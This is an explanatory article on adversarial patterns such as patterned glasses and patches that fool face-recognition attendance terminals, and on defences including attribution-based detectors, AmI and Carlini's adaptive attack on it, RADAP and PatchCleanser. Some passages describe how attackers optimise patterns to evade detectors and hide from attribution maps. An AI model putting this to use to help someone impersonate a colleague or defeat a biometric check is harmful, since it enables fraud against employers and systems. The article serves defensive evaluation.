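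The rate on faces could be lower. ImageNet has many similar categories, such as dog breeds, so masking a few pixels may be enough to change the predicted category. When Ana scores 0.71 against a threshold of 0.40, masking is less likely to change the decision. In poor light she scores 0.48, and the same masking could easily push her below the threshold.

The test is better suited to detecting impersonation than dodging, because it works by masking the pixels that support an accepted identity. If the terminal reports no match, there is no such identity to test. The software could instead look for pixels that count against a match, but Jha and colleagues left out these negative attributions because they would have to repeat the analysis for every alternative label, which in an attendance system means every person in the gallery.

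### In what sense the test is causal

Masking is an intervention because the software changes part of the input, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the decision changes. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation. Integrated Gradients, which ranks the pixels to mask, only adds up slopes along a path of darkened images, so the ranking is not itself an intervention. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) uses a more directly causal score, which defines a pixel's importance as the average change in the prediction across many random sets of hidden pixels that include it.

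The test can show only that the decision depended on certain pixels, not whether those pixels belong to an attacker's pattern, a scar or unusual eyebrows.

A second problem is that a photograph with black dots scattered over it may be unlike any image the network was trained on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan warned in 2017 that a score may drop after masking simply because the picture looks unnatural. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the point and notes that nobody can then distinguish this effect from the loss of useful information.

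The arrangement of the masked pixels also matters. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution-guided masking with random masking and finds that isolated black pixels harm predictions, apart from the information they hide. The pixels with the highest attributions may be scattered across the object in a clean picture, whereas most of them fall inside the patch in a patched one. Some of the 33% of clean images that changed label may therefore have done so because of the isolated black pixels themselves. A control that masked the same number of random pixels would help separate the two effects, but Jha and colleagues report none.

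Other ways of masking also have drawbacks. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) considers replacing pixels with the average colour, random values or a blur of the neighbouring pixels, and finds no obvious neutral value. Blurring looks more natural, but inside a large patch the neighbouring pixels are also part of the pattern. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) discusses filling the masked area with a generative model, which takes a lot of computation and may recreate the hidden feature.

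A developer can also retrain the network so that masked images are no longer unlike its training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes an earlier proposal to do this using images with random pixels blacked out. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and an employer who uses a published face network would have to retrain every new version and then set the match threshold again.

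### A graded confidence score

Later in 2019, Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed order of masking with random samples. With a black baseline, dividing a pixel's attribution A_j by its brightness x_j gives the average gradient along the path, which they use as an estimate of how sensitive the decision is to that pixel. The software selects pixels for masking with probability

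P_j = |A_j / x_j| / Σ_k |A_k / x_k|

and produces a number of masked versions of the image. The attribution-based confidence (ABC) is the share of these versions that keep the original label. If 90 out of 100 do, the confidence is 0.90.

Computing the score requires only the trained network, not its training data, which is convenient for an owner who has bought a system. The score also does not assume that the most heavily masked image is always the worst case. However, its derivation makes a different approximation by ignoring the non-linear part of the attributions.

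The researchers tested the score on a network trained on handwritten digits. It was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 26% of pictures of letters and 19% of pictures of clothes. A system that required a score above 0.85 would reject three genuine digits in ten and accept about a quarter of the letters. They report that the score was low on most images attacked with the banana, toaster and baseball patches, but they show this only as curves. They also acknowledge that an attacker could target the attributions, a weakness that matters for defences built for faces.

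### ML-LOO and the spread of the scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, compute attributions by masking one pixel at a time. If x_(i) is the image with pixel i set to zero and c is the label the network chose, the attribution is

φ_i = f(x)_c − f(x_(i))_c,

the drop in the probability of that label. Each score comes from a real intervention, but a face crop would need 12,544 passes through the network.

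The detector then measures how widely the scores vary using the interquartile range, the gap between the score that a quarter of the pixels fall below and the score that three quarters fall below. This range was usually larger for attacked images. The full version repeats the measurement for units inside the network and trains a small classifier on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images to combine the results.

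Yang and colleagues report detection at fixed false-alarm rates, which makes their results easier to apply to a terminal. The table covers the CW attack on two network designs, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Images and network | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33% | 84% | 98% |
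| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7% | 66% | 88% |

A detector that looks excellent at 10% can be almost useless at 1%. In the example with 10 attacks, the last row at 1% would mean about 10 false alarms and probably at most one detection.

The detector's performance also depended on the attacks in its training data. After training on CW alone, it caught 82% of examples from one unfamiliar attack at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 21% from PGD and 4% from FGSM. After training on attacks of mixed strength, it caught 87% of those that made the network very confident and 12% of those that only just changed the label. An impersonation that barely passes the match threshold might also be hard to detect.

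Yang and colleagues did not test patches, and the interquartile range may be poor at detecting them. It ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the attribution scores, so very high scores inside a pair of glasses that covers 6.5% of the image might not affect it. The attack they tested that most resembles a patch is JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 46% of JSMA attacks with ResNet and 12% with DenseNet, lower than for CW in both cases. The share of total attribution in the few highest-scoring pixels might be a better measure for worn patterns.

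## Does attribution-based detection hold up on faces when the attacker knows about it?

An attacker who knows that a detector looks for suspicious attributions can try to design a pattern that doesn't produce them. The best-documented test of this on faces used a detector called Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), which examines neurons inside the network instead of pixels.

### Neurons for the eyes, nose and mouth

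Tao, Ma and colleagues argue in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) that a face recogniser normally relies on features people can see, such as the shape of the nose. They expect a successful attack to produce the wrong name through neurons that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

To find the neurons for the nose, the software first replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and records which neurons change more than the median for their layer. It then copies the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change no more than the median. Neurons that pass both tests are called "witnesses" for the nose. The software repeats this for ten photographs and takes a majority vote, then does the same for each eye and the mouth. Layers with up to 4,096 neurons had fewer than 20 witnesses for any one feature.

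The detector then runs a second copy of the network with altered neurons. It weakens non-witness neurons whose output is above the witnesses' average, and multiplies the output v of each witness by

1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − m) / (βσ)),

where m is the minimum output, σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' outputs in that layer, and β is a constant that Tao and colleagues set to 60. If the two copies name different people, the software raises an alarm.

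AmI was tested on VGG-Face, a closed-set classifier, with 100 altered image files for each attack. It detected 97% to 98% of square patches and 85% of patterned glasses, and averaged 94% across the attacks. It also raised false alarms for 9.91% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, it would flag about 98 of the 990 honest check-ins in the earlier example.

Strengthening the witness neurons caught only 8% to 19% of patches and glasses on its own, while weakening the other neurons caught 71% to 97%. Glasses were the hardest of the seven attacks to detect. Printed patterns seem to work partly by imitating facial features, so a misidentification may depend on the same neurons that AmI strengthens.

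### Carlini's attack

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini replied within months in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019), whose abstract is the word "No."

He computes each altered image without using the detector. He picks a wrong name at random and changes the picture slightly until the original network assigns it that name with high confidence. He then checks whether the second copy gives the same name. If not, he starts again. He always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts, so the detection rate for the final images was 0%. No colour value changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues had given him this limit privately, and it is about a third of the usual one.

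The two results are more compatible than they look. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7% passed and AmI caught the other 97%. AmI may therefore stop most attacks that nobody has tested against it, but an attacker with a copy of both networks can test images in advance and use only one that passes.

Carlini tested only untargeted attacks, in which any wrong name counts as success. If Ana needed the system to report Ben, she could not choose a new name at random, though she could vary the pattern. Carlini also didn't test patches or glasses, and his changes are much fainter than the errors that printing introduces. His result shows that AmI does not protect against faint digital changes, but it does not show how well AmI detects worn patterns.

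### The dispute over one setting

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) object in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that Carlini's evaluation counted only the images AmI missed, and that it used the default β = 60 when a different value would have detected his attack.

The first objection is weak, because an attacker also gets to select the images that work. The second has some support. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz reproduced the 0% detection rate at β = 60, then detected all the same images at β = 5. But they show this for only four images, selected because they had evaded detection at β = 60. They did not run a new search against the changed detector, as an attacker who knew the setting would.

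A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. When a witness's output is three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies it by about 1.20 at β = 60 and 1.60 at β = 5.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz also tried to reproduce AmI's original results with its public code. The next table compares the published detection rates with the rates they measured. The first two attacks each have two versions, which aim for different wrong names. BIM applies FGSM in several small steps.

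| Attack | Published rate | Rate reproduced at β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Matching the published rates required choosing β separately for different attacks. The owner of an attendance terminal cannot do this because she does not know which attack will come next. It is also unclear which β produced the published false-alarm rate of 9.91%, so the detection rates beside it may come from a different β.

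In March 2025, two of the three researchers, Ma and Ye, published a longer evaluation, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. It again tests AmI with β = 5 and does not propose a new detector. Ma and Ye generated 6,705 altered images with Carlini's code, but most of them did not fool the original network.

| Original network's answer | AmI's response | β = 60 | β = 5 |
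|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No alarm | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Alarm | 10 | 1,320 |
| Wrong | No alarm | 3 | 0 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 successful attacks, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the network still classified correctly (about 92%), so a flag was little evidence that the network's answer was wrong.

The table's β = 60 column covers only 4,264 images, so the columns are not directly comparable. The correctly classified images had also been through a failed attack, and Ma and Ye do not report how often AmI flags untouched photographs at β = 5. If it flagged them at a similar rate, about 910 of 990 honest employees would trigger an alarm.

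Ma and Ye found that AmI's results also changed with the operating system and the deep-learning software. An owner would therefore have to retest the detector after updating either one, even if the network stayed the same.

At its published setting, AmI does not stop an attacker who can check faint digital changes against both networks. No result in this exchange shows a setting that detects most attacks with few false alarms. The reproduced rates of 19% to 44% for patches and glasses are a reason to doubt the original claim, but none of these researchers tested an adaptive attack with either.

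### Fooling the recogniser and the attribution map together

A pair of patterned glasses gives an attacker thousands of pixel values to set, and many combinations may make the network report Ben. She can therefore search among them for one that also produces an innocent-looking attribution map. In the notation used for impersonation, her objective becomes

max over p of { S(f(A(x, p)), t) − λ · R(p) },

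where R(p) is the share of the attribution that falls on the pattern and λ sets how much she cares about hiding it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, used a similar two-part objective with faint changes to the whole image. They fooled classifiers and four kinds of explanation method at the same time, in tests that included skin-cancer diagnosis. According to the paper, this is possible because an attribution map describes only part of what the network does, so an attacker can change the decision through the part the map leaves out.

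Attributions can also change abruptly when the decision does not. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two pixel values, a and b. If a is 0.50 and b is 0.51, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives all the credit to b. Raising a to 0.52 raises the output by only 0.01 but moves all the credit to a. Many networks consist of similar pieces, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this structure to explain why tiny changes to an image can alter gradient-based maps almost arbitrarily.

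Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2017 by changing images imperceptibly so that the label stayed the same but the map looked very different. The new map could still be correct. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) point out in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* that the changes may have added stronger evidence for the same label elsewhere in the picture.

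They avoided this ambiguity by using patches. If the attacker can change only one region, that region must cause the wrong answer, and a good map should highlight it. They placed a patch covering 8.2% of the picture in a corner, away from the main object, and optimised it both to produce a chosen wrong label and to keep the map from highlighting it. They made the map with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activity in a late layer of the network.

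| Network | Patch | Chosen wrong label reported | Share of the map inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.26% |
| VGG19 | Optimised to hide | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Optimised to hide | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Optimised to hide | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The attribution method highlighted the hidden patches no more than a random area of the same size. Hiding the patches made the attacks succeed less often, but most still worked. On VGG19, hiding them barely reduced the success rate when any wrong label counted as a success.

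The patches were harder to hide from a method that covers the picture with a small black square, one position at a time, and maps how much the score falls. In a test on another network, 80.44% of the map lay inside an ordinary patch and 31.59% inside a hidden one. The lower figure is still almost four times the patch's share of the picture, so a detector that uses this covering method might catch some patches that gradient-based methods miss. However, the attacker had optimised only against Grad-CAM and could add the covering method to her objective.

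Zhang and colleagues likewise found that an image designed to fool one kind of explanation often fails to fool another, and they suggest combining several. An attendance system could raise an alarm if any one explanation looked suspicious. This would make the attacker's search harder, but it would also cause more false alarms. Three methods that each flag 2% of honest check-ins could together flag up to 6%.

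These attacks used image files, whereas a worn pattern has to meet both goals after it is printed and as the wearer moves. Jha and colleagues suspect a trade-off, because the physically realisable patches in their tests concentrated the attribution in a few pixels. The hidden patches show that a digital attack can avoid this concentration. Whether printed glasses could also hide their influence is untested.

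*eXIAA* (2025) extended the manipulation to Integrated Gradients maps, the kind used for masking. On ImageNet, it changed the maps while the network's confidence usually moved by less than 5 percentage points on average. The attack keeps the correct label, so it shows that the maps are fragile but does not produce a hidden impersonation.

Some attribution-based detectors are unreliable even against attackers who don't try to evade them. *PASA* (2024) tested a simple version of ML-LOO that uses only the spread of the Integrated Gradients scores. Its average AUC was 0.90 on handwritten digits but 0.51 on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.50. The paper's own detector adds noise to the image and measures how much the prediction and the attributions change. At a 1% false-alarm rate,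 it caught 82.2% of CW attacks on one CIFAR-10 network but 6.8% on another.

### Explaining a similarity instead of a label

Most of these methods explain the score for a label. An open-set attendance system has no such score, so they have to explain the similarity between the new embedding and a stored one instead. With Integrated Gradients, a developer could use F(x) = S(f(x), g), where f(x) is the embedding of the camera picture, g is the stored embedding and S measures their similarity. The attributions would then add up to the camera picture's similarity to g minus a black picture's similarity to g. This calculation requires the stored embedding but not the enrolment photograph.

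*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) uses a different method, designed for such comparisons. It changes the camera picture in 500 small steps to lower its similarity to the gallery image, then blurs the record of the changes into a map. The regions that changed most are those that supported the match. Zhang and Günther adapted this procedure from their earlier method for attacking face recognisers.

If Ana impersonates Ben, it may be better to explain the margin between his score and hers than his score alone. This would show which pixels favoured Ben over Ana and leave out those that raised both scores equally. It might single out the adversarial pattern more clearly, but nobody appears to have tested it as a defence, and it would not help with an outsider who has no record.

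Speed also limits attribution-based detection. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) reports a time of 61 seconds on an ordinary processor for xFace, which needs 2,260 passes through the network to produce one map. xFace's maps were sometimes no better than chance at identifying the regions that mattered.

Ozturk and colleagues instead built a network whose similarity score is a sum of comparisons between small squares of the two faces. With 33 squares of 28 by 28 pixels, it averaged 95.07% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace, and took 0.29 seconds. Because the network computes the score from these comparisons, an attacker could not make the attribution map hide the squares that produced it, but she could still try to get a high score. The network averages the squares' embeddings without first scaling them to the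 same length, so a pattern that produced a very long embedding in a few squares might dominate the result.

The researchers also blurred the most important regions, usually the eyes and nose, and found that similarity fell both between pictures of the same person and between pictures of different people. A masking test on faces would therefore probably lower honest employees' scores too.

None of these three face studies tests its maps against an attacker, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for face verification.

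### When there is no suspicious match to explain

When an attacker dodges recognition, the masking test has no accepted identity to examine. In a one-to-one check, the software could instead map which pixels made Ana's image differ from the record she claimed. Zhang and Günther's method can produce such a map, but they doubt it makes sense for every non-matching pair, since two different people may differ everywhere.

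AmI would have a similar problem if a developer adapted it to an open-set system. The original and altered networks might both return "no match", and AmI would raise no alarm because they agreed.

A printed photograph of Ben poses the opposite problem, because his eyes, nose and mouth are all in the crop and all support the match. Masking a few pixels may leave the rest of the printed face intact, and AmI would strengthen the neurons that recognise it. Both methods look for decisions based on the wrong evidence, but here the recogniser is using the right features, taken from a print instead of a live face. Neither method appears to have been tested on such prints.

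## Which other defences have been tested against patches worn on or near the face?

Other defences treat a patch as an obstruction on the face. They train the recogniser to cope with it, remove it from the picture, check the picture piece by piece, or use a sensor that ordinary patterns are not designed to fool. Most of the tests used patterns added to image files.

*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared several defences on the same faces. The table shows how often a closed-set recogniser identified the right person out of 100 while an attacker tried to dodge recognition. In the last two columns, the attacker also knew the defence.

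| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask | Glasses, adaptive attack | Face mask, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.43% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% | – | – |
| DOA | 80.07% | 3.15% | 24.58% | 1.20% | 3.15% | 1.20% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% | 5.18% | 0.44% |
| SAC | 92.97% | 30.76% | 90.66% | 79.24% | 14.42% | 69.83% |
| RADAP without its grid step | 94.00% | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% | 16.45% | 4.61% |
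| RADAP | 94.01% | 84.72% | 91.28% | 83.55% | 82.85% | 81.81% |

### Training on covered faces

DOA, which trains a network on faces with computed patterns inside rectangles, did poorly here despite good results in 2019, and it lowered accuracy on clean faces. It reached only 30.77% even against randomly placed rectangles, so the unfamiliar shapes of the glasses and masks do not fully explain the failure. One advantage is that DOA has no separate detector for an attacker to evade, so its results are the same in the adaptive test.

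A simpler kind of training blanks out parts of each face without computing an attack. Liu and colleagues trained a network on faces with irregular blobs blanked out, but it still identified nobody correctly when the attacker added patterned glasses. The training did help when they gave the software the exact outline of the glasses and let it black them out. This network then reached 91.42% accuracy, compared with 64.23% for a network with ordinary training.

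Cohen and Sharif tested DOA against printed glasses, on a recogniser for near-infrared pictures. The training lowered accuracy on clean faces only slightly, from 99.80% to 99.56%. The researchers took ten pictures of each of three people wearing the glasses. Dodging still succeeded in 29 of the 30 pictures. Impersonation succeeded in 11, compared with 29 for the same design without DOA. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because ten of the 11 came from one wearer and the targets differed between the two networks.

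### Finding the patch and covering it

RADAP combines training on incomplete faces with a second network that looks for the patch:

1. The second network, called a segmenter, marks every pixel that it considers part of a patch.
2. The software divides the picture into an 8-by-8 grid. In a 112-by-112 crop, each square contains 196 pixels.
3. If the segmenter has marked more than 14 pixels in a square, the software blacks out the whole square.
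4. The recogniser identifies the person from what remains.

Liu and colleagues trained the segmenter on patterns in random shapes so that it would not depend on the outline of a particular accessory. Without the grid step, it found the patches almost perfectly when the attack was not designed to evade it, but an adaptive attack cut accuracy on patterned glasses from 91.39% to 16.45%. With the grid step, accuracy fell only from 84.72% to 82.85%, perhaps because the attacker has to hide nearly every pixel in a square from the segmenter to keep that square visible.

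The result for the adaptive attack needs confirmation. To compute the attack, Liu and colleagues replaced the segmenter's yes-or-no decision for each pixel with a smooth curve that has a gradient. The grid step makes a second yes-or-no decision, and if the attack did not approximate that one too, an attack that did might do more damage.

The patches were also easier to defend against than real ones in some respects. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a printed pattern can change it by more. The segmenter was not tested on the blur, shadows and folds of a worn object either. However, stronger colours might make a patch easier to find.

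Attendance systems usually compare embeddings, so the open-set results are more relevant to them. Liu and colleagues used the segmenter without retraining it and set the threshold to give a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often the system still matched people to their own records under an attack that did not target the segmenter.

| Recogniser with RADAP | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
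|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained with MagFace | 98.10% | 76.03% | 97.60% | 66.90% |
| Larger IResNet50 network | 99.53% | 96.46% | 99.23% | 90.60% |

The smaller network would miss about a quarter of the people wearing patterned glasses and a third of those wearing patterned masks. This may be because removing the patch also removes useful parts of the face. A phone app with a small recogniser could therefore get less protection than a server with a larger one. Liu and colleagues report the adaptive attack only for closed-set recognition.

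Another defence repaints the patch instead of blacking it out. Wang and colleagues describe DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The software adds noise to the picture and uses the model to restore it, several times over. The restored versions differ most in the patch, so the software uses those differences to find the area to repaint. For face recognition, the repainted area has to look like the person at the camera, as well as realistic. If the model paints realistic eyes that don't look like Ana's, her similarity to her own record could fall.

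### Patches that leave little to find

A detector that looks for conspicuous regions may miss a patch that blends into the picture. Dutta and Zhang (2025) designed such a patch in *IAP*. Their software looks for a region that strongly affects the network's decision and has enough texture to hide changes. It then adjusts the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their basic colour, and penalises changes that people would notice.

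The patch covered 14% of the image and, on a set of face photographs, made four networks misidentify faces as a chosen person in 94.5% to 99.4% of attempts. In a separate study, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with the originals. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs with an invisible patch and 94.5% of the pairs with a patch made by a more conventional method.

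Dutta and Zhang tested six patch defences on ImageNet photographs, not faces. The table shows how often the network still gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Defence | Ordinary visible patch | Invisible patch |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |

The researchers had computed these patches against the recogniser alone. They did not need an adaptive attack because the detectors relied on a feature the patches no longer had. RADAP was not among the six, but it would need the same test because its segmenter was trained on patches whose changes are probably easier to see.

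The threat to a check-in camera is smaller than these figures suggest. The software computes each patch for one photograph, with full access to the network, and hides it in that photograph's texture. A printed patch on a moving face would have to match the wearer's skin and the light at the terminal. Dutta and Zhang report about 70% success with printed patches, but on objects rather than faces. The method is better suited to an uploaded enrolment picture, because the attacker controls the file and an administrator would probably see nothing wrong with it.

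### Checking the picture in pieces

Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, make an attack detector harder to fool by cutting the face into nine rectangles of random sizes. The software enlarges each rectangle to the size of a full picture, and a network judges whether it contains part of an attack. If the network flags even one rectangle, the system rejects the picture, so an attacker has to hide the pattern in all nine without knowing where the cuts will fall.

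The researchers tested the method on image files with patterns for the forehead and glasses. The table shows the share of patterns that got past the detector when the attacker had a full copy of it.

| Detector examines | Forehead patterns missed | Glasses patterns missed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole face | 100% | 99.14% |
| Nine equal pieces | 95.25% | 68.63% |
| Nine random pieces | 59.13% | 36.50% |

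When the attacker knew the method but not the network's parameters, the random version missed at most 3.8% of the patterns. A stronger attack that put more weight on fooling the detector raised the share of missed glasses patterns to 9.13%. Keeping the detector secret therefore helps a great deal, but an attacker might obtain it from a phone app that runs the check on the device.

A terminal could draw new cuts for each of several pictures. If the results were independent, a forehead pattern that passed 59.13% of the time would pass three checks in a row about 21% of the time. In practice the results would be related, because the pattern stays the same.

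In the test with a leaked detector, the random version wrongly rejected none of the 526 clean faces, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. When Xie and colleagues trained a detector on one face collection and tested it on another, it rejected up to 3.75% of clean faces. At the highest rate, it would reject about 37 of 990 honest check-ins. The clean images were ordinary photographs, so the results do not show how often the detector would reject people wearing a plaster on the forehead or harmless patterned glasses.

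### Masking with a guarantee

PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, can prove for some images that no patch up to a given size will change the answer. It uses a set of masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it:

1. The software applies each mask to the picture in turn and records the name the network gives. If all the names agree, it reports that name.
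2. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture that gave a minority name and applies all the masks again, one at a time.
3. If a minority name stays the same under every second mask, the software reports it. Otherwise it reports the majority name.

The proof assumes that the network would recognise Ana's unpatched face under every pair of masks. One mask, m, hides the patch, so the picture with m applied is identical to Ana's clean face with m applied. The network therefore names Ana under m, and cannot give the same wrong name under every mask. The second round rejects any wrong minority name because one of the second masks is m. Adding m leaves a clean face under two masks, which the network recognises as Ana. If Ana is the minority name, the network still names her when any second mask is added to m, so the second round accepts her name.

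The defender therefore has to know the largest patch to expect, and the network has to recognise people with two areas of that size hidden. This is realistic for a small sticker, but a PatchCleanser mask large enough to cover patterned glasses hides both eyes, and a second one can hide the nose and mouth. This is probably why PatchCleanser did much better against stickers than against glasses or face masks in Liu and colleagues' test.

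In an attendance system, the method could also reject honest users. Suppose Ben checks in without a patch, but his similarity score drops below the match threshold when a mask covers his eyes. Adding a second mask is unlikely to restore the match, so the method may return "no match" as its final answer after the second round. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have seldom applied certified defences to face recognition.

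### A common test in 2025

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks. In the first, software had to separate clean faces from attacked ones. In the second, a recogniser had to keep working under attack. The teams received examples of ten attacks, but the final test used four, three of which were new to them. The organisers computed the gradient-based attacks on an ArcFace network that the entries did not use.

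All the attacks were digital. Two made faint computed changes to the image, one of them only in small regions. The others damaged pixel values or drew a grid of black lines over the face. None imitated glasses, a hat or a mask.

The next table gives the detection results, with the official combined score (lower is better). The last column applies each entry's error rates to the earlier example of 10 attacks in 1,000 check-ins.

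| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean faces flagged | Combined score | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 7 | 23% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 12 | 6% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 12 | 68% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 13 | 6% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 16 | No alarms |

In that example, the winning entry would raise about 34 false alarms a day and Team-Roma's about four. An employer might reasonably prefer Team-Roma's detector, even though it misses more attacks, because a guard could investigate every alarm. Its main weakness was the grid of black lines, which it often misclassified as clean faces, so a detector that looks for computed noise can evidently miss a plain obstruction.

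In the second task, the organisers multiplied the share of attacks that failed by one minus the equal error rate. The last two columns of the next table show the success of the attack confined to small regions, which was the competition's closest attack to a patch.

| Entry | Robustness score | Equal error rate on clean faces | Local dodging | Local impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 0.5123 | 4.11% | 40.63% | 19.84% |
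| Gradient Ascent-0 | 0.4239 | 12.90% | 27.57% | 13.87% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 0.4193 | 13.11% | 30.52% | 14.07% |
| SaeidUCC | 0.2393 | 39.24% | 41.15% | 46.82% |

Team-Roma won by blurring each picture slightly before recognition. Blurring removes faint noise, but it would probably do little against a printed pattern, which is already smooth so that it still works when photographed. The two Gradient Ascent entries, which used a network to restore the picture first, resisted the local attack better but made about three times as many errors on clean faces. SaeidUCC used adversarial training and did poorly, but this is weak evidence about the method in general because the recogniser was unreliable even without an attack.

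### Infrared light, depth and several views

A near-infrared camera supplies its own invisible light, so it works in the dark and does not record many colours that an ordinary camera does. To adapt the patterned glasses to these cameras, Cohen and Sharif photographed a printed scale of greys with one and limited their search for patterns to the shades it could capture. Wearers then tested the glasses in a dark room against six networks, including the one trained with DOA.

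On average, dodging succeeded in 98.33% of the pictures and impersonation in 77.77%. The paper's summary gives a dodging rate of 96.66% or more, but its detailed results show 93.33% for one network, or 28 of 30 pictures. The networks always returned the closest match among up to 361 people. A match threshold would have made dodging even easier and might have stopped some impersonations.

The attackers had full access to the networks. When they wore glasses computed for a different but related network, dodging succeeded in 23% to 63% of the pictures, and impersonation in at most 37%. When the two networks had unrelated designs, impersonation never succeeded. Using near-infrared light therefore does not make a recogniser safe, but the attack is harder for an outsider who has to guess the network.

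A terminal could require a match in both ordinary and infrared light. A single print would then have to make the wearer match Ben on two cameras that record its colours differently, which should make impersonation harder. Dodging would become easier, because the wearer would only have to prevent a match on either camera.

Depth sensors are good at detecting a sheet of paper or a screen, since neither is shaped like a head. Patterned glasses leave most of the head's shape visible, so a depth check, like a blink test, can miss them. A liveness check would have to examine the glasses themselves to detect them.

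According to *Face De-Identification*, anti-spoofing software can detect flat accessories, which limits their use against commercial systems. Attackers have responded with three-dimensional patterns. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes AT3D, which alters the settings of a three-dimensional face model to produce a textured piece that can be 3D-printed and worn on the face. *Face De-Identification* reports that, in physical tests, such pieces evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. A printed piece with relief may also be harder than a flat sticker for a depth sensor to distinguish from a face.

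Embodied Active Defense, a 2024 method, gathers several views and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, actively uses information from the surroundings to detect patches. A fixed terminal could approximate this by asking the user to turn her head. The *AdvHat* sticker lost some of its effect when wearers lifted their heads, so an extra view could expose a pattern that works only from the front. An attacker who knows the requested poses can include them in her search for a pattern, as she already does for small movements, but the same pattern then has to work in every pose.

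### Measures outside the model

A product's test certificate may not cover patterned accessories. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test and report presentation attack detection, and the organisers of the 2025 challenge based their detection error rates on it. Tremoço and colleagues note that NIST's large evaluations include presentation attacks but do not explicitly address adversarial machine learning. A buyer would have to ask which objects the testers wore and whether they computed the patterns against that product.

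Cohen and Sharif recommend having a person check for suspicious accessories, which they consider expensive but immediately possible. This check costs least at supervised enrolment, where the member of staff can also compare the employee with an identity document. At daily check-in, a terminal could ask people to remove unusual glasses and send anyone who cannot to a supervisor. People who wear medical or religious coverings need an alternative that does not count as a failed check.

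A second factor that Ben can lend to Ana, such as a card or PIN, adds little protection. He may be more reluctant to lend her his unlocked phone for the day. A record from his work, such as a login or a signed delivery, is harder for Ana to produce without also doing his job.

Supervisors can also compare check-ins with other records. Someone who is marked present but opens no doors and uses no computer is worth questioning. Someone who fails several times and then passes with a similarity score just above the threshold is also worth questioning, although bad light can cause the same pattern. Limiting the number of attempts before a supervisor steps in would help too.

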